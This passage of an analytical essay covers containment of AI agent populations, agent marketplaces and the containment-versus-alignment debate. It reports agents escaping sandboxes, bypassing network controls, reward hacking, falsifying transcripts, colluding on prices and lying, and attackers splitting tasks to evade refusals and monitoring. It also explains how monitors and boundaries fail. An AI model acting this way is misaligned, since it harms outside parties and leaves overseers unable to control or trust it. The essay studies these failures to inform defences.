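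A breaker can also miss a message that spreads slowly enough to stay below the threshold. An attacker who learns the threshold might deliberately trip the breaker to shut down the company's agents. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm, for example if it has charged a customer but not yet recorded the order. The agents' tools need a way to safely undo or complete interrupted tasks.

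### Quarantine

Quarantine cuts an agent or group off from the rest while people examine it. It reduces *R* by shortening the time an affected agent has to spread a message. If an agent would reach 40 others over ten hours, at a steady four an hour, quarantining it after two hours limits it to 8 and lowers *R* from 2 to 0.4. Wu and colleagues recommend also revoking any permissions the agent has not yet used, but they haven't tested these defences.

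*BlindGuard* (2025) tested a similar measure, which cuts the outgoing links of agents that a detector flags. It made attacks less successful in chains of agents, where messages travel slowly. Star-shaped networks were riskier because everything passes through the central agent. In one case, the detector wrongly flagged a harmless central agent, and cutting its links stopped it from passing anything on. In randomly connected networks, a wrong answer could still spread by other paths if the detector made early mistakes.

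The operator must also decide whether to quarantine agents that received the message but seem fine. If an affected agent has contacted 40 others and each has a 5% chance (*p*) of being affected, quarantining them all catches two affected agents on average and interrupts 38 unaffected ones. When agents work in groups of ten, the operator can isolate a whole group and lose much less work.

Restarting an agent doesn't clear a message saved in its memory. The operator may have to restore a copy of the memory from before the exposure, which erases any legitimate notes made since.

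Investigators can accidentally release the message themselves. After the exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's credentials, Anthropic's staff posted the prompt that had worked in Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker to the thread that would let them notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Storing such samples where no agent can read them would have been safer.

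### What changes between one system and many

Most of these measures have some use for a single system, but they do a different job in a population.

| Measure | Value for one system | Value for a population |
|---|---|---|
| Contact limits | Small, beyond what its sandbox already does | Reduce *R*, and cap an outbreak if groups are fully separate |
| Structured messages | Limit what it can tell people and other software | Leave less room for instructions that spread |
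| Quotas | Cap its costs and activity | Reduce *R* if they count deliveries, and cap total costs if copies share them |
| Narrowing authority | Little until it delegates work | Stops permissions growing along a chain, but not agents combining them |
| Revocable identities | Let the operator withdraw its access | Let the operator remove one agent and keep the rest working |
| Circuit breakers | Stop a run that behaves oddly | Catch patterns that no single run would reveal, at the risk of halting everyone |
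| Quarantine | Much the same as switching it off | Gives a message less time to spread |

Several modest measures can together slow spread a lot because their effects multiply. In the example with *R* at 2, halving contacts per hour, the time before quarantine and the adoption rate would bring *R* down to 0.25. Training might halve the adoption rate, but it wouldn't work against a message that persuades every copy of a model. The company would then have to rely on limits that work whatever the agents believe, such as separate groups, enforced quotas and narrow permissions.

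Nobody has yet published a test of these measures together in a large working population. Wu and colleagues propose comparing matched runs that use training alone, isolation alone, both or neither. They would measure the harm prevented, the false alarms and the effect on legitimate collaboration.

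## Agent economies with guarded borders

The company with the online shop can limit what its agents send and spend because it owns all of them. It can't limit a supplier's agent that negotiates prices with them, or a customer's agent that places orders. When agents have many owners, shared limits have to come from the marketplace where the agents meet. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose marketplaces that set such limits and have controlled links to the human economy. Their proposal responds to an idea about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear.

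### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and argue that a group of agents may reach this level before any one agent does. They call such a group a patchwork AGI. Safety research mostly assumes instead that AGI will be a single system built by one developer. The agents in a patchwork AGI would pass each task to whichever of them had the right skill or tool, much as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. Nobody would have to design the group, and it might form without anyone noticing. The group could reach that level gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a program that was much better at dividing up work. It could also hire people for narrow jobs, as long as the agents set the goals.

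This matters for containment because developers mostly test and restrict agents one at a time. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Splitting the work got it past the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. People directed the campaign, so it wasn't a patchwork AGI, but it shows that checks on individual agents can miss what a group is doing. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the whole system.

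The hypothesis depends on individual agents having uneven skills. Tomašev and colleagues point out that models can reason at PhD level and still make embarrassing mistakes on easy tasks. They also note that most models couldn't handle software tasks that take a person three hours, but this is out of date. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single agent may become general sooner than they suggest. Groups also improve as their agents do, so this doesn't settle whether a single agent or a group will become general first.

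Another premise is that specialists will be cheaper than one model that does everything. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, though this reason for using specialists weakens as general models get cheaper. But agents don't need different models to complement one another. Nearly all the agents on the OpenAI message board ran on the same model, and they still divided the work because they had different information, budgets and access.

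Agents must also be able to find and communicate with one another. This premise is the most likely to hold, since companies are already building standards for it, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol.

### Would coordination costs prevent it?

A group of agents is more capable than its members only if the benefits of working together outweigh the resources it takes. Tomašev and colleagues accept that if connecting agents continues to take a lot of resources, the network will stay sparse and the risk will be delayed. But they warn that if connecting agents comes to take almost none, the network could grow faster than the safeguards.

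The experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) give mixed evidence. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and found 266 using 27 million tokens. Agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million, but they had instructions to search only the core code, where the group found roughly half of its flaws. Within the core code, the two approaches used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. On this task, which is easy to divide, the overhead of coordination didn't outweigh its benefits, but coordination didn't clearly save tokens either.

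Building a computer game was harder because the parts depend on one another. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make one. With older models, larger teams got a smaller share of their changes into the finished program. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by not editing one another's files. All the games were bad, though Sonnet 5 agents were the only ones that both shared work and got most of it accepted.

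Groups of agents can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents. The facts known to all four supported the wrong option, while those known to only one agent supported the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

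These costs are real, but they vary a lot between models, and the newest models did best in two of the three experiments. Relying on these costs as a barrier would be unwise, especially after what OpenAI's agents achieved together.

### What crosses the border

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, introduced the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. The economy's permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside world, and vice versa. A sandbox economy can be built intentionally, or it can emerge because many people start using agents. According to the paper, the likely default is an accidental and highly permeable one, which in practice means agents taking part in the ordinary economy.

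The table applies the idea to money, data and actions.

| | Impermeable | Semi-permeable | Permeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Play money that nobody can exchange | An agent currency, exchangeable under limits | Ordinary payments |
| Data | A fixed copy loaded in advance, with results only for the researchers | Selected sources, through gateways that check each request | The open web |
| Actions | None outside the market | Proposals that a person or a checking program must approve | Anything the agents' accounts allow |
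| Suitable use | Testing | Real work with bounded stakes | Work whose failures outsiders can absorb |

A border is mainly meant to stop a failure inside the agent economy from spreading. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices, faster than people could react. A separate currency would give some protection against such a collapse spreading. If the exchange converts at most $10,000 a day into dollars, a collapse inside can drain no more than that each day by that route. But bad data can also spread losses across the border. If an outside lender uses the market's prices to value a customer's property, a false price could lead to a bad loan of any size, even if no agent currency leaves the market.

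A fully sealed economy would avoid both problems, but *Virtual Agent Economies* calls it useless for anything beyond experiments. A market for agents is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel that lets it do so is also a possible way out. Tomašev and colleagues call this tension the leakage problem.

### Four layers of defence

The framework in *Distributional AGI Safety* surrounds the market with four layers, on the assumption that no single measure will be enough.

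| Layer | Main mechanisms | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Gated border, verified identities, reputation, charges, limited roles | Agents that each seem acceptable but do harm together |
| Safety of each agent | Certification, reliable shutdown, an individual sandbox, alignment training | An unreliable or hijacked agent joining the market |
| Monitoring | Live risk measures, human overseers, test attacks, tools for investigating incidents | New behaviour that the rules didn't anticipate |
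| Regulation | Liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Owners who profit from risks that others bear |

Market design includes dividing the market into sections. For example, an agent that runs code couldn't directly contact an agent with access to data, but would have to send its request through a slow, monitored gateway. The market would also have circuit breakers and caps on how quickly a group could acquire computing power or create new agents.

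Most safety requirements for each agent are familiar from single systems, but shutdown is more complicated because an agent may have delegated parts of its job. Stopping the agent must also stop those parts, wherever they are running. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that strict containment of each agent is fully achievable and cite the impossibility proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, though that proof concerns predicting harm rather than enforcing a boundary.

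Monitors would look for signs of a patchwork AGI, such as a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information and begin solving problems none of them could solve before. They would keep their thresholds secret and change them, so that agents couldn't stay just below them.

Regulation would make someone liable when a group of agents causes harm. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to company law, under which a court can hold a firm responsible without working out which employee was at fault. Insurers could then charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them, and agents without cover would be kept out of any market that required insurance.

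Four layers protect better than one only if they don't all miss the same attacks. Several of these layers use AI models to judge other AI models. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the game project at once, 18 of them gave their work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A monitor built on the same model as the agents could easily share their blind spots.

### Reputation, audit trails and charges

A reputation system records how each agent has behaved and lets others see the record before they deal with the agent. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a version in which a marketplace gives a seller a digitally signed certificate for each successful sale. A buyer can check the signature, but the certificate is only as trustworthy as the marketplace that issued it. An agent with a poor record would lose access to important jobs.

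For risky jobs, overseers could also require an agent to deposit money that it loses if it's caught cheating. This deters cheating if the deposit multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than the gain. If cheating brings in $1,000 and overseers catch one case in five, the deposit has to exceed $5,000. Small owners may not be able to afford that, even if their agents are honest.

An audit trail records who asked for what, which agents did the work and what each passed on. In a market, it is mainly useful for tracing a bad result back through a chain of agents with different owners, who could otherwise blame one another. It has to be tamper-proof, like the ledger in the Airlock design, and it helps only after something has gone wrong.

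Charges for harm to others work like a pollution tax. Suppose agents share a database and one can earn 1 cent by adding a duplicate entry. If the duplicate slows the other agents' searches, costing them 3 cents in total, the agent gains but the market as a whole loses. A 3-cent fee removes the incentive. Tomašev and colleagues suggest setting such a fee automatically, based on how closely a new entry resembles existing ones, but they recognise that repetition is sometimes useful, for instance when one agent independently confirms another's result.

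Another option is a tiny charge on every interaction. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents competing for limited computing capacity submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. At a tenth of a cent per request, this would have cost the agents $2,400, or about $20 per accepted job, giving them good reason to stop. The charge would also discourage agents from sending warnings, unless warnings were free.

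Fines and lost reputation are incentives rather than containment, although a fee deducted in advance from a fixed budget also limits how much an agent can do. The parts of the framework that would hold against a hostile model are the gated border, the spending caps and the limits on what each role can access.

### A financial analysis, from request to border

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the patchwork idea with a financial report that four agents prepare together. The example is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a single current agent with search and coding tools could write such a report alone. It can still show how a piece of work moves through the safeguards, and the figures used here are invented.

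An investor asks whether to buy shares in a manufacturer. The request enters through a gateway, which records it and gives the coordinator, agent A, a budget of $20. Agent A can hire other agents but cannot access the web or the investor's money.

Agent A hires agent B to find a company's accounts and recent news. B can read only approved sources. One news article contains a hidden instruction to recommend the company's shares, and a filter at the gateway should remove it. If the filter misses the instruction, B might slant the information it passes to A, but B's role gives it no way to place an order.

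Agent C extracts the figures from the accounts. Revenue rose from $460 million to $480 million, but C misreads the second figure as $840 million. Agent D then calculates growth of 83% instead of about 4%. D's calculation is correct for the figures it received, and it can't see the original accounts because its role covers only calculations. Agent A summarises the results and recommends buying.

Before A's group gets paid, an AI judge compares the report with the accounts. If the judge notices the error, it withholds payment, and the audit trail leads to C, whose owner has to answer for the mistake. If the judge misses it, the report reaches the border.

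The consequences depend on what the border lets through. If only data crosses, the investor reads the report and can look up the revenue figure herself. If a trading program acts on the report automatically, money and actions cross too. Requiring her approval for orders above $10,000 limits how much she can lose but doesn't improve the advice. If a thousand investors use the same four agents, their trading programs could place $10 million of mistaken orders within seconds without any order exceeding its limit. The border therefore also needs to limit the combined orders based on one analysis.

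### How agents behave in experimental markets

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed. The available experiments test how agents trade rather than how well a border holds, but they are still relevant to whether market rules would steer agents as intended.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed simulation. Agents acting for up to 100 customers ordered meals or building work from agents acting for up to 300 businesses. A customer's benefit was *V × F − P*, where *V* was the value of the order (twice its average price), *F* was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* was the price paid. A customer whose order lacked one requested item therefore lost the full price paid.

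The best models came close to the highest possible total benefit when the search tool gave them the three most suitable businesses. But when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave response speed 10 to 30 times the advantage of quality. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may choose better, but the bias shows how a market can reward speed over quality without anyone intending it.

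Prices can be unreliable too. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) used AI agents to repeat a classic experiment in which buyers and sellers all post offers. Human traders usually settle near the price where supply equals demand, but the AI agents did not get as close to it. A framework that uses fees to guide behaviour may therefore set them too low or too high if it assumes that agents respond as human traders do.

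In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents spent a week trading real goods that belonged to 69 employees, without asking the owners to approve anything. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. This was in effect a semi-permeable economy. Each person had a budget of $100, and the border was the point where colleagues met to exchange the goods. The worst published outcome was that someone bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

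Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38. Yet people rated the deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. A market that relies on customers' complaints or ratings to find bad agents would have missed this difference in prices.

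Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had agents trade books for employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat, agents ranked two books in the same order as their owners 61% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. Researchers reran the markets dozens of times and again found that the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did.

In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of small businesses in a simulated economy over 58 runs, and many went bankrupt. They found that financial pressure could change which tools agents chose and how often, and that the ways out available to a struggling agent were often harmful, such as dark-web activity. This is a problem for a framework that relies on charges and forfeited deposits, because a fine large enough to deter a healthy business may push a failing one towards more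 harmful behaviour.

### Collusion and farmed reputations

Agents can collude without being told to. Anthropic had three to eight agents with the same costs sell the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. Competition also pushes sellers towards the same price, so the test for collusion is whether the price stays well above cost. Anthropic judged that the agents were colluding.

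Tomašev and colleagues propose searching transaction records for suspicious patterns, such as money moving in a circle or supposedly independent agents fixing prices. This should work better against agents that collude by trading or talking with one another than against agents that collude only by watching public prices. The operator could hide those prices from sellers, but then honest sellers couldn't respond to competition either.

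Training can make collusion more or less likely. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed cartels and refused refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training that taught the model to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training of Opus 4.8. But a marketplace's operators cannot control how visiting agents were trained.

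Reputation has a similar weakness, because an agent can build a good record in order to exploit it. It might do 200 honest jobs worth $5 each, then use that record to win one worth $5,000 and cheat. Counting only past jobs of similar value would help, although new agents would then struggle to get started. An owner could also create hundreds of agents that praise one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests requiring proof that a distinct human is behind certain accounts, which makes fake agents more expensive but doesn't stop real people from renting out their identities.

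*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market in which sellers can advertise poor goods as good ones, and buyers learn the quality only after paying.

### Who guards the border?

A company that runs its own marketplace can send every message and payment through its own servers, as Bansal and colleagues did in their simulation. In an economy with thousands of owners, any owner can give their agent a second connection to the outside. An owner whose agent reads the live web while competitors wait for a gateway would make more money, and everyone would share the added risk. *Virtual Agent Economies* therefore describes permeability as a collective property that no single participant controls. The paper discusses outlawing deals with unregistered agents. Such a ban would need enforcement across borders, or traders would move to the most lenient country.

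Tomašev and colleagues argue that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one model. This is true of transactions that go through the market, but OpenAI's agents communicated through a software store that nobody had intended as a channel, and agents with different owners have many more places to communicate.

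Human reviewers at the border would soon have too much to check. If 1,000 agents each propose ten outside actions a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each action, the market would need about 42 full-time reviewers. These reviewers might not catch much if they became as inattentive as Anthropic's coding testers. If people reviewed only the largest transactions, agents could avoid review by splitting a large transaction into small ones.

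Effective enforcement also concentrates power. Whoever runs the identity register and the gateways can shut out a competitor or let a favoured agent through. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture this infrastructure and use it against the market. Several independent operators would be harder to capture than one, but they would have to agree on which agents to exclude. Until they did, an agent banned by one operator could keep trading through another.

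## Containment and alignment compared

When a marketplace bans a dishonest agent, it limits damage that better training might have prevented. Developers can spend money and engineers' time on stronger containment or on better-behaved models. Hardly anyone argues for doing only one, but people disagree about which to rely on first, meaning which one has to work when the other fails.

### The argument for containment first

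1. Training changes how likely a model is to misbehave, but doesn't make misbehaviour impossible.
2. Companies run agents so many times that even rare misbehaviour will happen.
3. An enforced boundary blocks an action whatever the agent is trying to do.
4. Anyone who wants to limit harm should therefore rely first on boundaries.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and training can even make misbehavior more likely. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the place where the library was stored, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has seen, but some slip through. It also finds it hard to separate cheats from legitimate shortcuts, since developers often want an agent to find shortcuts. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during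 one of the training runs behind the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

The second premise is simple arithmetic if enough of the runs offer an opportunity to misbehave. Most of the criticism concerns the third premise, which is true only while the boundary holds. In the virtual-machine test that Schneier endorsed, the tester suspected that GPT-5.6-Cyber would get out, and it did so often enough to remove all doubt. Even running the machine with a display gave the model more to attack.

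OpenAI's sandbox had several layers, and agents got past them one at a time. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. The network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then bypassed them through the software store.

Boundaries also do little to prevent harm an agent does through permitted access. Suppose the online shop lets an agent refund customers up to $50 each. The limit prevents a $5,000 refund, but the agent could still send $50 to each of 10,000 customers who never complained, at a cost of $500,000. A daily cap of $2,000 would reduce that loss, but during a product recall it would delay refunds that customers are owed. Telling a deserved refund from an undeserved one takes judgement, which has to come from the agent or from a person checking its work.

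This gap is likely to grow. Anthropic argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, the losses from not deploying them weigh heavily in favour of adoption. Companies will then give agents more access, and agents will be able to do more of the possible harm without crossing the containment boundary.

### The argument for alignment first

1. Models keep getting more capable.
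2. An agent with a reason to get out will look for a way.
3. Complex systems have holes, and the people who run them can't find every one.
4. Boundaries will therefore fail sooner or later against an agent that wants to get past them, so lasting safety depends on agents that don't want to.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the OpenAI incident, calls it a "losing battle" to focus solely on securing test environments. A company can harden its sandboxes, she argues, but its agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motivations they will try their hardest to find holes. Her argument still leaves room for good sandboxes. She also wants shared minimum standards, enforced on every company, so that models are no longer motivated to cheat on tests.

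There is good evidence for the second and third premises. The longer OpenAI let its agents work on a problem, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the company always tries to patch escapes but that it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Green reports that in September, after OpenAI had begun rebuilding its defences, it paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached a remote chatbot.

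More capable models also help defenders. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly and find weaknesses before other agents do. Attackers have the advantage of needing only one hole, but defenders can read the configuration, remove a service or switch everything off. It isn't clear yet which side gains more from more capable models.

The third premise is also weaker for simple boundaries than for complex ones. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems for nuclear power plants, told Booth that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. OpenAI's sandbox could connect to a service for downloading packages, so in her view it was never truly sealed. Greater capability doesn't help an agent use a connection that doesn't exist, although it may help the agent persuade someone to add one. Most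 agents need some connection to be useful, so disconnection suits dangerous tests better than everyday work.

The second premise holds only if the agent has a reason to get out, and developers can remove some of those reasons without solving alignment. OpenAI's agents, for example, were often stuck on impossible tasks. In Anthropic's Siren tests, stating the limits of the sandbox prevented most of the newer models' excursions.

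A bigger difficulty for the conclusion is that nobody can yet verify alignment. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in a million, a developer would need about 3 million test runs without misbehaviour. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the test, and only if the model had not recognised the test and behaved better because of it. The theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues rules out a perfect checker for harm, so some doubt will remain however good the tests become.

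Some of the strongest advocates of this view admit that they have no solution. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a post from AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, argues that better infrastructure and safeguards won't be enough as models improve and that developers must fix the training process, but concedes that nobody knows how. Fixing training may be the right long-term goal, but a company already running agents also needs something it can check now.

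### How each one affects the other

Weak containment during training can make a model less aligned, so containment and alignment are not as separate as both arguments imply. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, through an interface with no way to set the time. It discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and received a reward. The attempt would have earned no reward if the sandbox had worked. Rewarding such attempts teaches a model that breaking out of bounds works.

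Containment can also make matters worse if it leaves an agent with a task it can't do. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to probe their environment when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. A developer who tightens a sandbox therefore has to check that the agent can still complete its tasks, or give it an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is expanding its use of automated graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

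Better alignment makes boundaries more reliable in turn, because fewer agents attack them and some may report the holes they find.

### What happens over a million runs

Suppose a company runs an agent a million times, the agent tries to misbehave in 0.1% of runs, and the boundary stops 99% of the attempts. The expected number of escapes is the number of runs times the rate of misbehaviour times the boundary's failure rate, which is 10.

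1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10

The table shows how much each measure contributes.

| | No boundary | Boundary that holds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always misbehaves | 1,000,000 escapes | 10,000 escapes |
| Agent that misbehaves in 0.1% of runs | 1,000 escapes | 10 escapes |

Two imperfect measures together do far better than either alone. Making either one ten times better cuts the expected number of escapes from ten to one, so the company should work on whichever is cheaper to improve. Without that improvement, ten escapes may still be too many, and the chance of having none in all million runs is less than one in 20,000.

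The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, but software rarely fails that way. A hole that one agent can use is usually open to all of them. If there is a 1% chance that the boundary has a hole every misbehaving agent would find, the expected number of escapes is still 10, but there is now a 99% chance of no escapes and a 1% chance of 1,000. A test of a few hundred runs would probably find nothing wrong.

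The result is much worse if agents can tell one another what they find. Suppose each misbehaving agent again has a 1% chance of finding a way out, but the first to succeed leaves instructions where later agents can read them. On average, the first success comes after about 100 attempts. All the remaining misbehaving agents then escape, so the expected number of escapes is about 900 instead of 10, even though the model and the boundary are no worse than before.

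The instructions might also persuade agents that would otherwise have behaved well. If the agents in 1% of the roughly 900,000 runs remaining after the discovery read the message and acted on it, there would be about 9,000 more escapes. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where METR found that more than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack.

A quick response can recover much of the loss. If the million runs take a month, about 33 agents misbehave each day. If the hole is closed within a day of its discovery, about 33 of them would get through, rather than all those that misbehave during the rest of the month.

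A second boundary helps only if it fails independently of the first. If one boundary stops 99% of attempts, adding an independent one that does the same reduces the expected number of escapes per 1,000 attempts from 10 to 0.1. If both depend on the same kernel or shared service, one flaw could defeat both, and the second adds little. OpenAI's technical report recommends overlapping, independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks, and warns against assuming that any one of them is fully robust.

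Misbehaviour and escape may not be independent either. An agent determined enough to ignore its instructions may also be unusually persistent in attacking the boundary. The company should therefore test the boundary with agents that are trying to get out, because results from ordinary runs would overstate how well it holds.

### The dispute over the OpenAI incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the July attack primarily as a security issue, and later came to see it as models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July under the label "Security" and called the attack an unprecedented cyber incident. By late August, it had identified four patterns of misalignment that contributed: agents cheated to earn rewards, persisted with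 tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation and adopted goals from one another.

Several security specialists saw a more ordinary failure. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research suggested that a company that says its model escaped the sandbox may be admitting that it built the sandbox wrong. The law professor Kate Klonick quotes both in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), and argues that the models escaped because someone failed to close off a way out.

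*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* argues for this view on engineering grounds, noting that agents should never be able to alter the record of their own actions and that monitoring a sandbox's network traffic is standard practice. METR found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, although OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see.

Later evidence supports much of the criticism. OpenAI had given many agents a shared credential and had let the test continue after an alert. Green adds that when the company rebuilt its software store in July, it didn't patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. But "left the door open" is too simple, because the agents also exploited flaws that nobody had known about, which routine patching would not have fixed. Klonick wrote four weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. Guido's firm later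 ran the test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber got out of a standard virtual machine, so competent use of ordinary tools might not have been enough.

People who study alignment drew a different lesson. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the case a textbook example of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways its creators didn't intend. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought even OpenAI's August report treated a deep problem as a mostly ordinary one.

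Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway, which is misalignment under any ordinary definition. This holds even if, as a sceptic could argue, it is unsurprising that the agents hacked something when they were taking a hacking test with their usual safeguards off.

The two explanations are compatible. If OpenAI had removed the route through the store, the agents couldn't have reached Hugging Face that way. If the agents had stopped when they found their tasks impossible, the same flaws would have done no harm that week, though a human attacker or a later model might have found them. Calling the incident a containment failure or an alignment failure mostly matters for what companies do next and who is responsible.

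On the first question, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They agree with the security specialists that known methods would have prevented the attack, and expect extra investment in controlling agents to achieve more than extra investment in alignment. But they don't think control is a solved problem, and are only cautiously optimistic that it can keep pace with more capable models. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This matters to anyone who favours containment first, because containment protects people only if companies build it.

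Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also supports stronger containment, but he told Booth that people should prepare for the possibility that even best practices won't be enough.

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn investigators against focusing on the models' behaviour instead of the environment and management's decisions. They fear that this focus could supply the company's defence. By early November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident.

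Klonick has a related worry that describing models as too capable to contain also advertises them. She favours mandatory incident reports, independent containment audits and liability for harm to outsiders over a law centred on a kill switch. These proposals don't depend on settling the dispute about alignment. OpenAI trained the models and built the sandbox, so it was responsible for both, whichever failure contributed more.

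### What OpenAI's hundredfold figure measures

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task during the same hacking test. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's system prompt and harness (the agent's runtime). In the technical report, OpenAI also gives a similar figure for the set-up used by its coding agent, Codex, and describes the experiments as preliminary.

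The wording suggests a best result rather than an average, and OpenAI gives the ratio but not the underlying rates. A hundredfold drop could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%, which would have very different consequences for a company with a million runs.

The comparison changed the model's instructions and surrounding software, so it doesn't measure the effect of better training. It doesn't clearly measure containment either, because OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the instructions, which rely on the model's compliance, from that of the software, which can also enforce limits. The hundredfold drop in the tendency would presumably reverse if someone left out those instructions and that software.

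A hundredfold reduction would have left about 7 agents in the July attack instead of 700. Seven agents might never have found one another or organised. But a single agent found and shared the Hugging Face credentials that the others used, so the harm might have fallen by much less than a hundredfold.

OpenAI had left these protections out on purpose to measure the most its models could do. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. But a developer who adds all these safeguards to a capability test learns less about what the model could do without them. When a test requires removing the safeguards, safety depends almost entirely on the containment boundary. This is a strong reason to rely first on containment in dangerous tests, even for someone who would rely first on alignment in a finished product.

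### The approaches side by side

| | Containment | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | Every harmful route crosses a boundary, and the boundary holds | Good behaviour in training and tests carries over to new situations |
| What it costs in usefulness | Blocks some legitimate work, and new tasks need new permissions | Takes away little access, but may make a model refuse or stop when it should continue |
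| How developers test it | They attack the boundary, inspect its settings and sometimes prove its rules | They sample the model's behaviour and read its reasoning |
| How it scales with capability | Disconnection stays strong, but complex software gets easier to break | A model may understand its instructions better, but may also recognise tests, and its mistakes can do more damage |
| How it fails | All at once when agents find a hole, or unnoticed through permitted access | Rarely in any one run, or in many runs at once when copies meet the same trigger |

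Containment makes an AI system less useful whenever a boundary blocks a useful action. Alignment takes a lot of work during training, but one well-behaved model can then do many jobs without a new set of rules for each. This gives companies a reason to hope that alignment will let them loosen their boundaries, and a reason to loosen them before they have good evidence that it's safe.

If an engineer confirms that a computer has no network connection, that remains true whichever model runs on it, until someone changes the hardware, but evidence about a model's behaviour has to be gathered almost from scratch for each new version. A boundary can still change without anyone noticing. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over a few days can combine to open a gap, so a boundary that passed its tests in May may need testing again in June.

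### When good agents make a bad group

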